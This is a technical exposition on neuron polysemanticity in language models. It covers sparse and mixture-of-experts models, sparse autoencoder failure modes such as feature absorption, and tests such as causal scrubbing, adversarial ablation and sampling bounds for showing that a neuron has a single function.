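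- Seven depend on commas and full stops.
- Three respond to more specific things: the word "as", the phrase "called out", and verbs of physical action.

The neuron can still have a single function even though its weights have five roles. Suppressing it on "believed", for example, helps keep it specific to speech. The researchers also measured the neuron's value before the nonlinearity, which falls to about −7 on some occurrences of "is" and "are". GELU maps such a value to almost exactly zero, so the neuron has practically no activation on those occurrences, even though its input varies a great deal.

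The weights for "as" and for physical actions fit the speech label less well and could indicate a second function. To find out, we would need to know whether they ever activate the neuron on text without speech, and how the neuron then changes the prediction. The grouping also depends partly on judgement. The weight for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73, so most of its effect occurs on other words.

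The method can also miss good descriptions. The functions can use tokens at most eight positions away, and most check only a single token. For a weight involved in closing strings, the best function without context scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the function use earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83. These Python functions also can't easily express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Some weights that failed probably have a single role that these functions can't describe.

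Even a perfect score would show only on which tokens a weight matters. Showing that the weight has a single function in the strict sense would also require showing what it does to the model's predictions on those tokens.

### Keeping only a few neurons active

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activations, as SoLU does, but more strictly. Its main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each. At every token, it keeps the eight highest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Features therefore can't be carried by small activations that a later step enlarges, as they seem to be with SoLU.

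The sparse model was trained on *TinyStories*, a collection of short children's stories. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the text that activated it most strongly, then used that description to predict which of 20 new excerpts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 86.6% for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from limiting activations rather than from the greater width.

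This is a large improvement, but a neuron with more than one meaning can still score highly. Excerpts that activated a neuron strongly were more likely to be chosen for the test. If a second meaning accounted for one of the ten active excerpts, a description that left it out could still be right on 19 of the 20 excerpts, or 95%. Korznikov and colleagues also read examples at several levels of activation for 20 random neurons, and found a specific concept for each. That makes common second meanings less likely, though rare ones could still go unnoticed.

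The circuits, each of which explains a single prediction, were also small. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model assigned to its prediction, and the median was 12 neurons.

Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, did not get cleanly interpretable neurons even when they allowed only one to be active at a time. The results may differ because children's stories contain relatively few features and this model has about 41,000 neurons. A model gains less from combining unrelated contexts in one neuron when it has enough neurons for most of them, so this model's result may not carry over to more varied text.

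Korznikov and colleagues then trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. Two networks can therefore compute nearly the same thing even if only one has neurons that are easy to describe. This shows that polysemanticity can come from compressing a computation into fewer neurons, and need not be part of the computation itself.

### Mixture-of-experts models

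Many large language models already have a form of sparse activation. They are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their sub-networks (experts). A neuron in one expert processes only part of the text, so it could have fewer unrelated things to respond to.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by dividing the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* into experts. Using 100 features and 20 dimensions, they compared a dense version with versions that split the dimensions equally among four, ten or 20 experts. Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, which means they had less superposition. The dense version always had the lowest error, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

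Features assigned to different experts can't interfere with each other, which helps explain the result. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture of experts with no interference at all, in which every possible combination of features has its own expert. If up to three of 100 features can occur together, this requires 161,700 experts. The separation was much less complete in the networks they trained, where 461 of 1,000 experts with ordinary random initialisation had no feature free of superposition.

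None of this shows that neurons in mixture-of-experts models have single functions. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean having less superposition, and nothing in their networks encourages features to align with single neurons. They also say it is uncertain whether their results apply to real language models.

The evidence from real models is less favourable. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other research from 2026, say that the active units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic. Some designs add further constraints to improve interpretability. Chaudhari and colleagues mention MoE-X, which has wide experts with ReLU activations, and Monet, which has far more experts than usual. Sending tokens to different experts limits which text a neuron receives, but the text that reaches one expert can still contain many unrelated things.

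### How much it helps and what it costs

Sparse training appears to reduce polysemanticity considerably in small models trained on simple text. The best evidence is the large gap between sparse and dense models in tests on general text, both for descriptions of neurons and for single weights. But nobody has measured what share of the neurons in any of these models has one function across contexts, where function includes both what activates a neuron and what it does. The improvement may also shrink as models grow, as it seemed to with SoLU. Gao and colleagues say that keeping weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

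The cost depends on the kind of sparsity. Limiting activations mainly requires more neurons. The main model of Korznikov and colleagues needed eight times as many as the dense model with the same loss. They trained 35 models of different widths and activation limits, and found that the loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and K is the number of neurons that can be active in a layer. Going from 64 active neurons to eight at the same loss requires about 2.3 times the width. This is a modest price, but the formula comes from five-layer models of children's stories.

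Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that hardware is fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion in other calculations. They expect better methods to close some of the gap, but they don't expect weight-sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

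They therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the two together, with learned connections at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, the dense model was about to close a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that an interpretable unit in a sparse model can correspond to a direction in a dense model whose own neurons remain polysemantic.

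## Are the units of sparse autoencoders free of the problem?

Researchers can look for clearer units in an existing language model by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations and studying the autoencoder's units instead of the model's neurons. These units are usually easier to interpret. But the training objective rewards having few active units, whether or not each has a single meaning, and it sometimes favours units that are incomplete or mixed.

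### What the objective rewards

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations a, for example from the residual stream, and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It gives the activations f of the autoencoder's units, which usually far outnumber the coordinates of a. The second line is the decoder, which tries to reconstruct a by adding up one fixed vector per unit, scaled by the unit's activation. Training minimises the average of

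‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss depends on its reconstruction error and total activation, not on what its units mean. Two autoencoders that match on both have the same loss, even if one has a unit for each concept and every unit in the other mixes several concepts. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that the units turned out to be remarkably interpretable compared with those from other unsupervised methods.

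The objective finds the right units in simple cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with four units on artificial data with four features. It learned one unit for each feature when the features occurred independently, but not when one feature occurred only alongside another.

### A unit that stays silent

The word "short" always starts with S. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by the direction s and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1. Its activation is then s + t on "short" and s on other words that start with S. Two autoencoders can reconstruct this perfectly:

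| | First unit | Second unit | Total activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Active on all S-words, adds s | Active on "short", adds t | 2 |
| Absorbed | Active on all S-words except "short", adds s | Active on "short", adds s + t | 1 |

If "short" makes up 1% of tokens and other S-words make up 9%, the average total activation is 0.11 for the first solution and 0.10 for the second. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. They prove that the penalty falls steadily as one moves from the first solution to the second, while the reconstruction stays perfect. (Many autoencoders require decoder vectors of length 1. The absorbed solution then costs 1.41 on "short", which is still less than 2.)

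Researchers found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One unit in an early layer seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", a word the model can spell. A second unit, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its output vector had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first unit's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating this second unit had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the unit's output, ablating the unit no longer had a significant effect.

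Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. The rates they reported are probably too low, because they counted only cases where the main unit was completely inactive and a single other unit dominated.

A unit with exceptions like this isn't polysemantic in the usual sense, since everything that activates the first unit may still start with S. But the label "starts with S" is inaccurate, because the unit doesn't activate on some inputs that start with S. Reading the texts that activate the unit won't reveal these exceptions, and an alarm built on such a unit would miss them.

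Feature splitting is a milder effect, in which one unit in a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower units in a larger autoencoder. A "maths" unit may become one for algebra and one for geometry. In Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found one unit for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". They don't consider this much of a problem, because both units are easy to identify. But splitting does mean that what counts as one meaning depends partly on the autoencoder's size. They also cite work that trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder vectors and broke an "Einstein" unit into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

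### When fewer active units mean more mixing

Too much sparsity can also make units polysemantic. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data with 50 features, an average of 11 of which were present at a time. An autoencoder that averaged 11 active units learned all 50 features correctly. When only five units were active, each unit also included positive components of features that tended to occur with its own and negative components of features that tended not to. In a language model, a unit for French poetry might therefore include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

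Units mix features because this improves the reconstruction. When only five units can be active to account for 11 features, a unit can reduce the error by also adding a little of the other features that are probably present. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that the researchers built from the correct features and also limited to five active units. They prove that when the limit is below the true number of features, training moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there.

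Allowing too many active units also caused mixing, but many units were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active units. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true number of features in a language model. They estimate the right number of active units from how similar the decoder vectors are, and in Gemma 2 2B their estimate matched the number that performed best at detecting known concepts.

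Features can also share a unit when there are too few units. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when sharing reduces the error. If concept A occurs on 1% of inputs, and A and B occur together on 0.6%, a unit for A alone leaves out B on that 0.6%. A joint unit for A and B wrongly adds B on the other 0.4%, so it has the lower error. In their simplified model, replacing a unit for A with a joint unit reduces the error whenever A occurs more often with B than without it.

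By contrast, features that share a neuron interfere with each other least when they rarely occur together. A mixture of features that often occur together is harder to notice, because one plausible label seems to cover it.

### Do the units separate concepts better?

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared autoencoder units with the original coordinates of two models, Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used five datasets with labelled concepts, such as four topics of news articles. For each unit, they measured how its activations were distributed on each concept, giving distributions p₁ to pₖ, and calculated

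separation = √{[H(M) − average of H(pᵢ)] / log₂ k}

where M is the average of the k distributions and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. A unit that is active on only one concept also gets 1. They then averaged the scores over all units. These are the results for Gemma on three of the datasets:

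| Units | Active on average | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | All | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 |
| Autoencoder, 16,000 units | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 |
| Autoencoder, 16,000 units | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 |
| Autoencoder, 65,000 units | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 |
| Autoencoder, 65,000 units | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 |

The autoencoders scored higher than neurons on every dataset and in both models. However, Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream after the last layer, so the results don't show whether autoencoder units are better than MLP neurons.

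A high separation score also doesn't show that a unit has one meaning. A unit with four clearly different levels of activation for the four news topics would score 1, even though it responds to all four. A unit with one level for sport and another for the other three topics would score only 0.64.

At a given width, the sparser autoencoder always scored higher in the table. This may be partly because units active on a single concept automatically score 1, and sparser units are more likely to be active on only one. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Fereidouni and colleagues also tried stricter limits on the number of active units, and separation sometimes fell. Cutting active units from 116 to 55 lowered it by 18% on one set of film reviews, and cutting them from 48 to 15 lowered it by 11.5% on another. These drops are consistent with the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe, but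 the score cannot show whether mixing caused them.

The published version also tests whether removing one concept harms others. In the autoencoder with 65,000 units and 93 active, zeroing the units most active for one part of speech reduced accuracy by 67.6 percentage points on that part of speech, and by just as much on the others. If the units had single functions, the damage should have been much more selective. A gentler method, which reduced activations only where they were typical of the target, reduced accuracy by 58.1 points on the target and 27.8 on the others. Both methods changed many units at once, so they can't show how many of the units were shared.

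Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 autoencoders. They gave a language model a description of a unit and asked it to rank three excerpts by how strongly they activated the unit. Guessing would be right one time in six. On average, the model was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of units that accounted for the largest share of activation, and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven autoencoder designs did not show it. But the units with the largest share are also likely to matter most in circuits, so it would be a mistake to assume that they are closer than average to having a single function.

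They also found one function spread over two units. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one unit was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. Yet their output vectors were similar, and adding either one made the word "aim" more likely in a set of test prompts. A circuit with only the first unit would suggest that the effect depends on "the", although the model can produce much the same effect after a possessive.

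Good scores on known concepts are not strong evidence that training has found the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that had some weights frozen at random values. When a classifier could use five units to detect a concept, the partly random versions were only 3–8% worse.

### Circuits of learned units

The main case for replacing neurons with learned units comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70m, then looked for circuits made of the learned units. On verb agreement, fewer than 100 units explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Crowdworkers also rated the units as significantly more interpretable than neurons. But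 the "neurons" in this comparison do not have to come after a nonlinearity, and Arora and colleagues later closed the gap in circuit size.

A second experiment is better evidence that the labels are useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier mostly learned gender. They found a circuit of 67 units, read texts from a general collection to see what activated each unit, and judged 55 of the units irrelevant to profession. They then ablated those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

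| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| 55 units ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 units ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The researchers could interpret essentially none of the neurons by reading examples, so they chose them using the balanced data, which should have given the neurons an advantage. The units' labels came from general text but correctly predicted the effect of ablating the units on biographies, so the labels carried over to another kind of text. The test did not check whether any of the 55 units also had a function unrelated to biographies.

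### What the units leave unexplained

An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. In the autoencoders Marks and colleagues used, the remaining error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They kept these errors in their circuits as unlabelled parts. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the labelled units alone did not account for the behaviour. When they described one agreement circuit by hand, they limited it to 86 parts, including some of these errors, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

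A small error can still matter a lot if it contains something needed for the task. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that much of the error consists of features the autoencoder failed to learn, sometimes called "dark matter". If so, wider or more specialised autoencoders might recover some of these features, though width also tends to increase absorption.

Even a perfect autoencoder would not give the original neurons single functions. If we train one on the MLP activations h, it approximates the activation of neuron j as

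hⱼ ≈ f₁d₁ⱼ + f₂d₂ⱼ + … + bⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributes to neuron j. Suppose a unit for Korean text contributes 0.8 per unit of its activation and a unit for HTTP requests contributes 0.6. Each unit has one meaning, but the neuron is active for both. The autoencoder has provided a useful list of the neuron's meanings, and the list has two entries. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream doesn't provide even that, because each of its units can combine the outputs of many neurons from several layers.

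## What evidence would show that a neuron has only one function?

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to list a neuron's meanings, but finding only one doesn't prove that the neuron has a single function, because the autoencoder may have missed others. No practical amount of testing can fully prove that a neuron has a single function across contexts, because one counterexample in an untested context would refute the claim. But tests can limit how common an undiscovered second function could be and where it might occur.

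As a hypothetical example, a researcher studying emails about appointments, with sentences such as "The meeting is on Tuesday", finds a neuron in a large model trained on prose and code. The researcher proposes that the neuron is active on names of days and makes words such as "morning" and "evening" more likely to come next. The tests below are ordered roughly by how demanding they are.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
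|---|---|---|
| The description predicts activity on the emails, at every strength | The neuron responds to one thing in this context | Whether the response affects the output |
| Changing the neuron has the predicted effect | It has the proposed effect in this context | Whether differences in strength also matter |
| Activations with the same description are interchangeable | The model uses little else from the neuron on this text | Whether other units hide an effect |
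| The results hold when other units are ablated in many combinations | Cancellation and backups probably hide nothing large | Other kinds of text |
| Random activations from broad text fit, with the same effect | Any second function is rarer than a known limit | Functions below that limit |
| Searches in separate domains find no exceptions | The neuron probably has one function across contexts | Triggers that nobody searched for |

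### Activity at every strength

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* proposes that a neuron should activate on every input its description covers and on no others. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates by this standard.

Suppose the emails contain 500 names of days. The neuron is active on 480 tokens, and 470 of them are names of days, so its precision is 98% and its recall is 94%. Most of the 30 names it misses are abbreviations such as "Tue". The researcher also calculates precision separately for strong and weak activations:

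| Activation | Active tokens | Names of days | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 150 | 150 | 100% |
| 2 to 4 | 250 | 248 | 99% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 80 | 72 | 90% |

The ten exceptions are all "tomorrow" or "tonight", so the researcher broadens the description to "words that say which day", which covers every active token. But the researcher wrote this description to fit the exceptions, so it needs testing on new text.

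In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, the later version of the study of single weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that 12% of weights in Pythia-70m passed on the text used to write their descriptions, but only 0.4% passed reliably on new text.

In a gated MLP, the researcher also has to examine negative activations. Gao and colleagues did something similar for their cleanest unit, examining excerpts from the top and bottom 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% of its activations on all the training text. These excerpts cover both tails and the middle of the distribution, which a list of only the strongest examples would not.

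### The predicted effect

Three predictions follow from the second half of the description. Ablating the neuron should make "morning" and "evening" less likely after the name of a day, and should have little effect elsewhere. Raising its activation on some other word should make "morning" and "evening" more likely after that word.

Suppose ablating the neuron raises the loss by 0.080 where the next word is "morning" or "evening". Ablating any neuron does some damage, so this increase needs a comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses random control sets, and the equivalent here is to ablate other neurons in the same layer that are active about as often. If they raise the loss by 0.002 on average, the 0.080 increase is specific to this neuron.

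Passing both tests is good evidence that the neuron has a single function within this context. The description could still be incomplete, because the neuron could carry further information in the strength of its activation. For example, its activation might be 6 on "Monday" and 3 on "Friday", and later layers might use the difference.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test whether a description leaves out anything the model uses. It treats a hypothesis as a list of replacements that should make no difference, then makes as many of them as possible at once:

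1. Write the hypothesis as a small diagram of a computation, and match each step to a part of the model.
2. Choose an input, start at the model's output and work backwards.
3. Where the hypothesis gives a part a meaning, replace its activation with one from a random input on which that meaning has the same value. Apply the same rule to everything that feeds into it.
4. Where the hypothesis says that a part is irrelevant, use its activation from any random input.
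5. Compare the average loss of this scrubbed model with the original's.

If a unit supposedly checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its activation on a list that begins with 5 must be interchangeable with its activation on a list that begins with 8.

The hypothesis is that our neuron detects only whether a word indicates which day. To test this, the researcher can swap its activations on "Monday" and "Friday", and on any two words that don't indicate which day. If this raises the loss by 0.002, compared with 0.080 for ablating the neuron, differences in activation within each group matter very little. If the loss rose by 0.030 instead, the model would be using those differences, perhaps to make "night" more likely after "Friday", and the description of the neuron would have to include this.

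Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether activation strength matters by forcing every unit in a circuit to take only two values. This often worked, although the results were noisy. One unit in the circuit for nested lists has three distinct levels, one for outside a list, one for inside a list, and one for inside a list within a list. It fails the two-value test, but this does not mean that it has several functions, because "depth of nesting" describes all three levels.

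Causal scrubbing scores are often well below 100%. Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, using a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%, and a more specific one that combined them scored 72%. A simple account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, scored 35%, then 86% after the researchers added several more routes for information.

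A false description can also pass scrubbing. If the only capitalised words after "on" in the emails are names of days, scrubbing cannot distinguish a neuron for names of days from one for any capitalised word after "on". Scrubbing on general text could, because such text contains phrases such as "on Broadway".

A hypothesis can also be misleading if it leaves out parts of the model that happen to hurt performance on the test data. For example, a model may have a useful rule and a separate mechanism that suppresses the rule where it does not apply. If the rule applies to every test input, the suppression only hurts performance, and ignoring it can make the rule seem to account for more of the model's performance than it does.

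Redwood Research also found that scrubbing can make interference look less harmful than it is. Suppose the same error e reaches the output by two routes, so the total error is 2e. If e has a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 4. Scrubbing may take the values on the two routes from different inputs, which makes the errors independent and reduces the variance to 2. The scrubbed model then performs better than it should, and a hypothesis that ignores a neuron's other meanings may get too high a score.

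### Why mean ablation is a weaker test

Mean ablation is weaker than replacing irrelevant units with random samples, because it removes the variation that might have revealed that a unit matters.

Suppose a neuron outside the circuit has an activation h of 0 on 90% of general text and 4 on the other 10%. A later neuron inside the circuit computes ReLU(h − 3) and, when active, pushes the model towards the wrong answer. On the task's own inputs, h is always 0. Mean ablation fixes h at 0.4, so the later neuron stays at 0 and the circuit works. If h is instead replaced with values sampled from general text, it is 4 in 10% of samples, which activates the later neuron. Sampling therefore shows that the circuit depends on the outside neuron staying inactive. With 50 independent neurons like this, at least one would be active in 99.5% of random samples.

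Gao and colleagues say their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing on both kinds of replacement. Values with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable in only some tasks. The researchers replaced the values of irrelevant units only with the mean, because early results suggested that using random samples was a much harder test to pass.

They argue that this does little harm, because an unnatural average should damage a circuit more often than it helps, and so should rarely make a bad circuit look good. They also rely on their evidence that the circuits are necessary for the tasks, but a necessary circuit can still be incomplete or wrongly described.

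Another common method replaces each unit's activation with its value on the other sentence of a pair. In one of the Python tasks, both members of a pair use the same variable name, so this method misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation finds that part because the name varies from pair to pair. Mean ablation is thus weaker than scrubbing but can be stricter than exchanging activations within pairs.

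### Random and adversarial ablation

Ablating all supposedly irrelevant units together can hide their effects. Suppose one neuron raises the score for "morning" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, but ablating either one alone changes it by 2. Ablating units one at a time can also hide effects. If either of two neurons is enough to predict "morning", only ablating both removes the prediction.

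*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts a part as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same when we ablate it fully or partly, alone or with any of the other unimportant parts. Twenty parts have over a million subsets even without partial ablation, so researchers have to choose which combinations to test.

One option is to choose at random. Each part has an importance g between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the part by

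m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Random choices measure the typical damage, but they can easily miss a rare combination that causes much more. The other option is to let an optimiser adjust the values of r to do as much damage as possible.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used both options on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were important on each token. The original model's loss was 2.71, and random ablation of the unimportant parts raised it only to 2.84. They measured the damage from adversarial ablation by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical:

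| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Removing certain combinations of parts can ruin the model's predictions, even if those parts seem unimportant under random ablation. The researchers trained the parts to resist adversarial ablation, and say that decompositions trained without it can do worse than random guessing when the ablations are chosen adversarially.

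But an unrestricted adversary is too strict a test. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add a random error of +0.01 or −0.01 to a score. The errors mostly cancel, typically leaving a sum of about 1 in size. An adversary can ablate the roughly 5,000 circuits with negative errors and leave a total of about +50, which would make even a correct description fail. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring the adversary to use the same ablations for a whole batch of text, since random errors differ from one input to the next. The figures in the table already include this restriction, so noise on individual inputs probably does not explain all the damage.

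The researcher would ablate our neuron by random amounts on words that don't identify the day, together with random selections of other neurons that seem irrelevant there, and then search adversarially for ablations that change the predictions. If the predictions stay about the same, cancellation or backups are unlikely to be masking a large effect from the neuron on this text.

These methods test whether a part matters on a given input, not whether it has only one function. A part that is necessary in two unrelated contexts can pass these tests, provided the description marks it as important in both. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a part contributed to one computation when its input was strongly positive and to an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. They added a separate penalty to encourage such parts to split.

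### What a clean sample rules out

The tests so far used only emails about appointments. The next step is to sample the neuron's activations at random from a wide range of text and check how many fit the description.

Suppose a second meaning accounts for a share p of all the tokens that activate the neuron. The probability that n random activations include no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding nothing:

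(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Random activations checked, with no exceptions | Possible share of a second meaning |
|---|---|
| 20 | Up to 14% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 1,000 | Up to 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Up to 0.03% |

One exception doesn't make the sample useless. If the researcher finds one in 1,000, the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

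A share of 0.3% can still be a lot of text. If our neuron is active on 0.2% of tokens, a second meaning at this limit would occur on six tokens per million, or 60 million times in 10 trillion tokens of training text.

The bound depends on random sampling. Suppose the selection method is only w times as likely to include an example of the second meaning as an example of the first. If the second meaning's true share is p, its share among the selected examples is

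p′ = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

A clean sample of 1,000 limits p′ to 0.3%, but we want to know p. If the method oversamples strong activations and the second meaning is usually weak, w might be 0.01, and the second meaning could then account for up to 23% of all activations. If the researcher reads only the strongest activations and the second meaning never reaches that level, w is 0 and the sample puts no limit on p. The same is true of a sample from one task if the second meaning never occurs in that task.

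One remedy is to sample at random within separate bands of activation, which makes it much harder to overlook a meaning that occurs only at low activations. If 200 examples from each of five bands all fit the proposed function, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 1.5% of any one band, or less than about 2.3% of each band if we want that confidence for all five at once.

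Even when the sampling is random, two other problems can raise the limit. A thousand activations from 50 documents may provide little more information than 50 independent activations, which would raise the limit to about 6%. The person or model checking the examples may also miss a second meaning, and if they miss it half the time, the limit doubles.

The bound also applies only to the share of activations, not to the share of the neuron's effect. A meaning that accounts for 0.2% of activations would produce about 9% of the total effect if each of its activations had 50 times the effect of the others. The researcher can address this by ablating the neuron everywhere except where the description applies, as in the recovery and inverse scores for single weights.

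Gao and colleagues ran a simpler check of this kind on their string-closing circuit. They claimed that one signal in an attention head was effectively constant, so they fixed it at a constant value on all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The description was a good approximation, but ignoring the signal's variation still raised the loss about 18% as much as removing the output.

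### Looking for exceptions in other domains

Suppose all 1,000 randomly sampled activations of our neuron are on words that indicate the day, and ablation has the same effect in novels and news reports as in emails. The researcher can be fairly confident that any second meaning accounts for less than 0.3% of activations. But the neuron could still have a different function in a domain that makes up a tiny part of the sample.

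The researcher therefore collects 300 random activations from each of ten domains. Nine domains have no exceptions, so a second meaning can account for at most about 1% of activations in each. In the tenth, database code, only 24 of the 300 activations are on words that specify a day. The other 276 are on the keyword "PRIMARY", which often comes before "KEY". Ablating the neuron on "PRIMARY" makes "KEY" less likely, so the neuron's effect differs there as well as its activity.

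Before calling the neuron polysemantic, the researcher should look for one description that covers both uses. Perhaps the neuron responds to the first word of common two-word phrases, such as "Tuesday morning" and "PRIMARY KEY". If so, it should also activate on "FOREIGN" in "FOREIGN KEY" and on "Los" in "Los Angeles". If it activates on neither, two separate descriptions fit better. As far as these tests show, it then has a single function within the emails and the other nine domains, but not across all contexts.

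The earlier bound was correct. If "PRIMARY" accounts for 0.1% of the neuron's activations in broad text, a random sample of 1,000 activations has a 37% chance of including none on that word. A computer search could have found the "PRIMARY" activations with less effort. A billion tokens would contain about two million activations of this neuron, and a simple word list could remove those on words such as "Monday" and "tomorrow", leaving about 2,000 on "PRIMARY". This works because the neuron's description is easy to turn into a rule, whereas a description such as "polite disagreement" would need a language model to judge each example.

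These searches should use text the model handles well. The Python model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied had a loss of 2.34 on Python and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. An odd activation in French would be weak evidence that one of its neurons has a second function, because the model never learned to use French. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim drew all their new text from the same distribution as the original text, and they leave open whether the descriptions hold on other kinds of text.

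A description is also more convincing if it predicts a mistake that nobody has yet seen. The nested-list circuit that Gao and colleagues found implies a second error besides the one on very long lists. Unmatched brackets in a comment should make the model treat a simple list as nested. When they wrote such a comment, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. A label that only summarised the original examples would not have predicted this.

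### Exactly one function, or mostly one?

The best argument for a strict standard is that rare exceptions can matter to someone who edits or monitors a model. For example, deleting our neuron to change how a model writes about days would also affect how it handles database code, and averaging the effect over all text would hide this.

Strict tests also matter because explanations that look correct for separate tasks may not combine into a correct explanation of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a false decomposition that has a separate part for each training input, built to reproduce the model's output on that input. It would match the model perfectly on the training data but explain nothing about how the model works. Requiring that unimportant parts be removable in any combination rules it out, because the unimportant parts left in would interfere.

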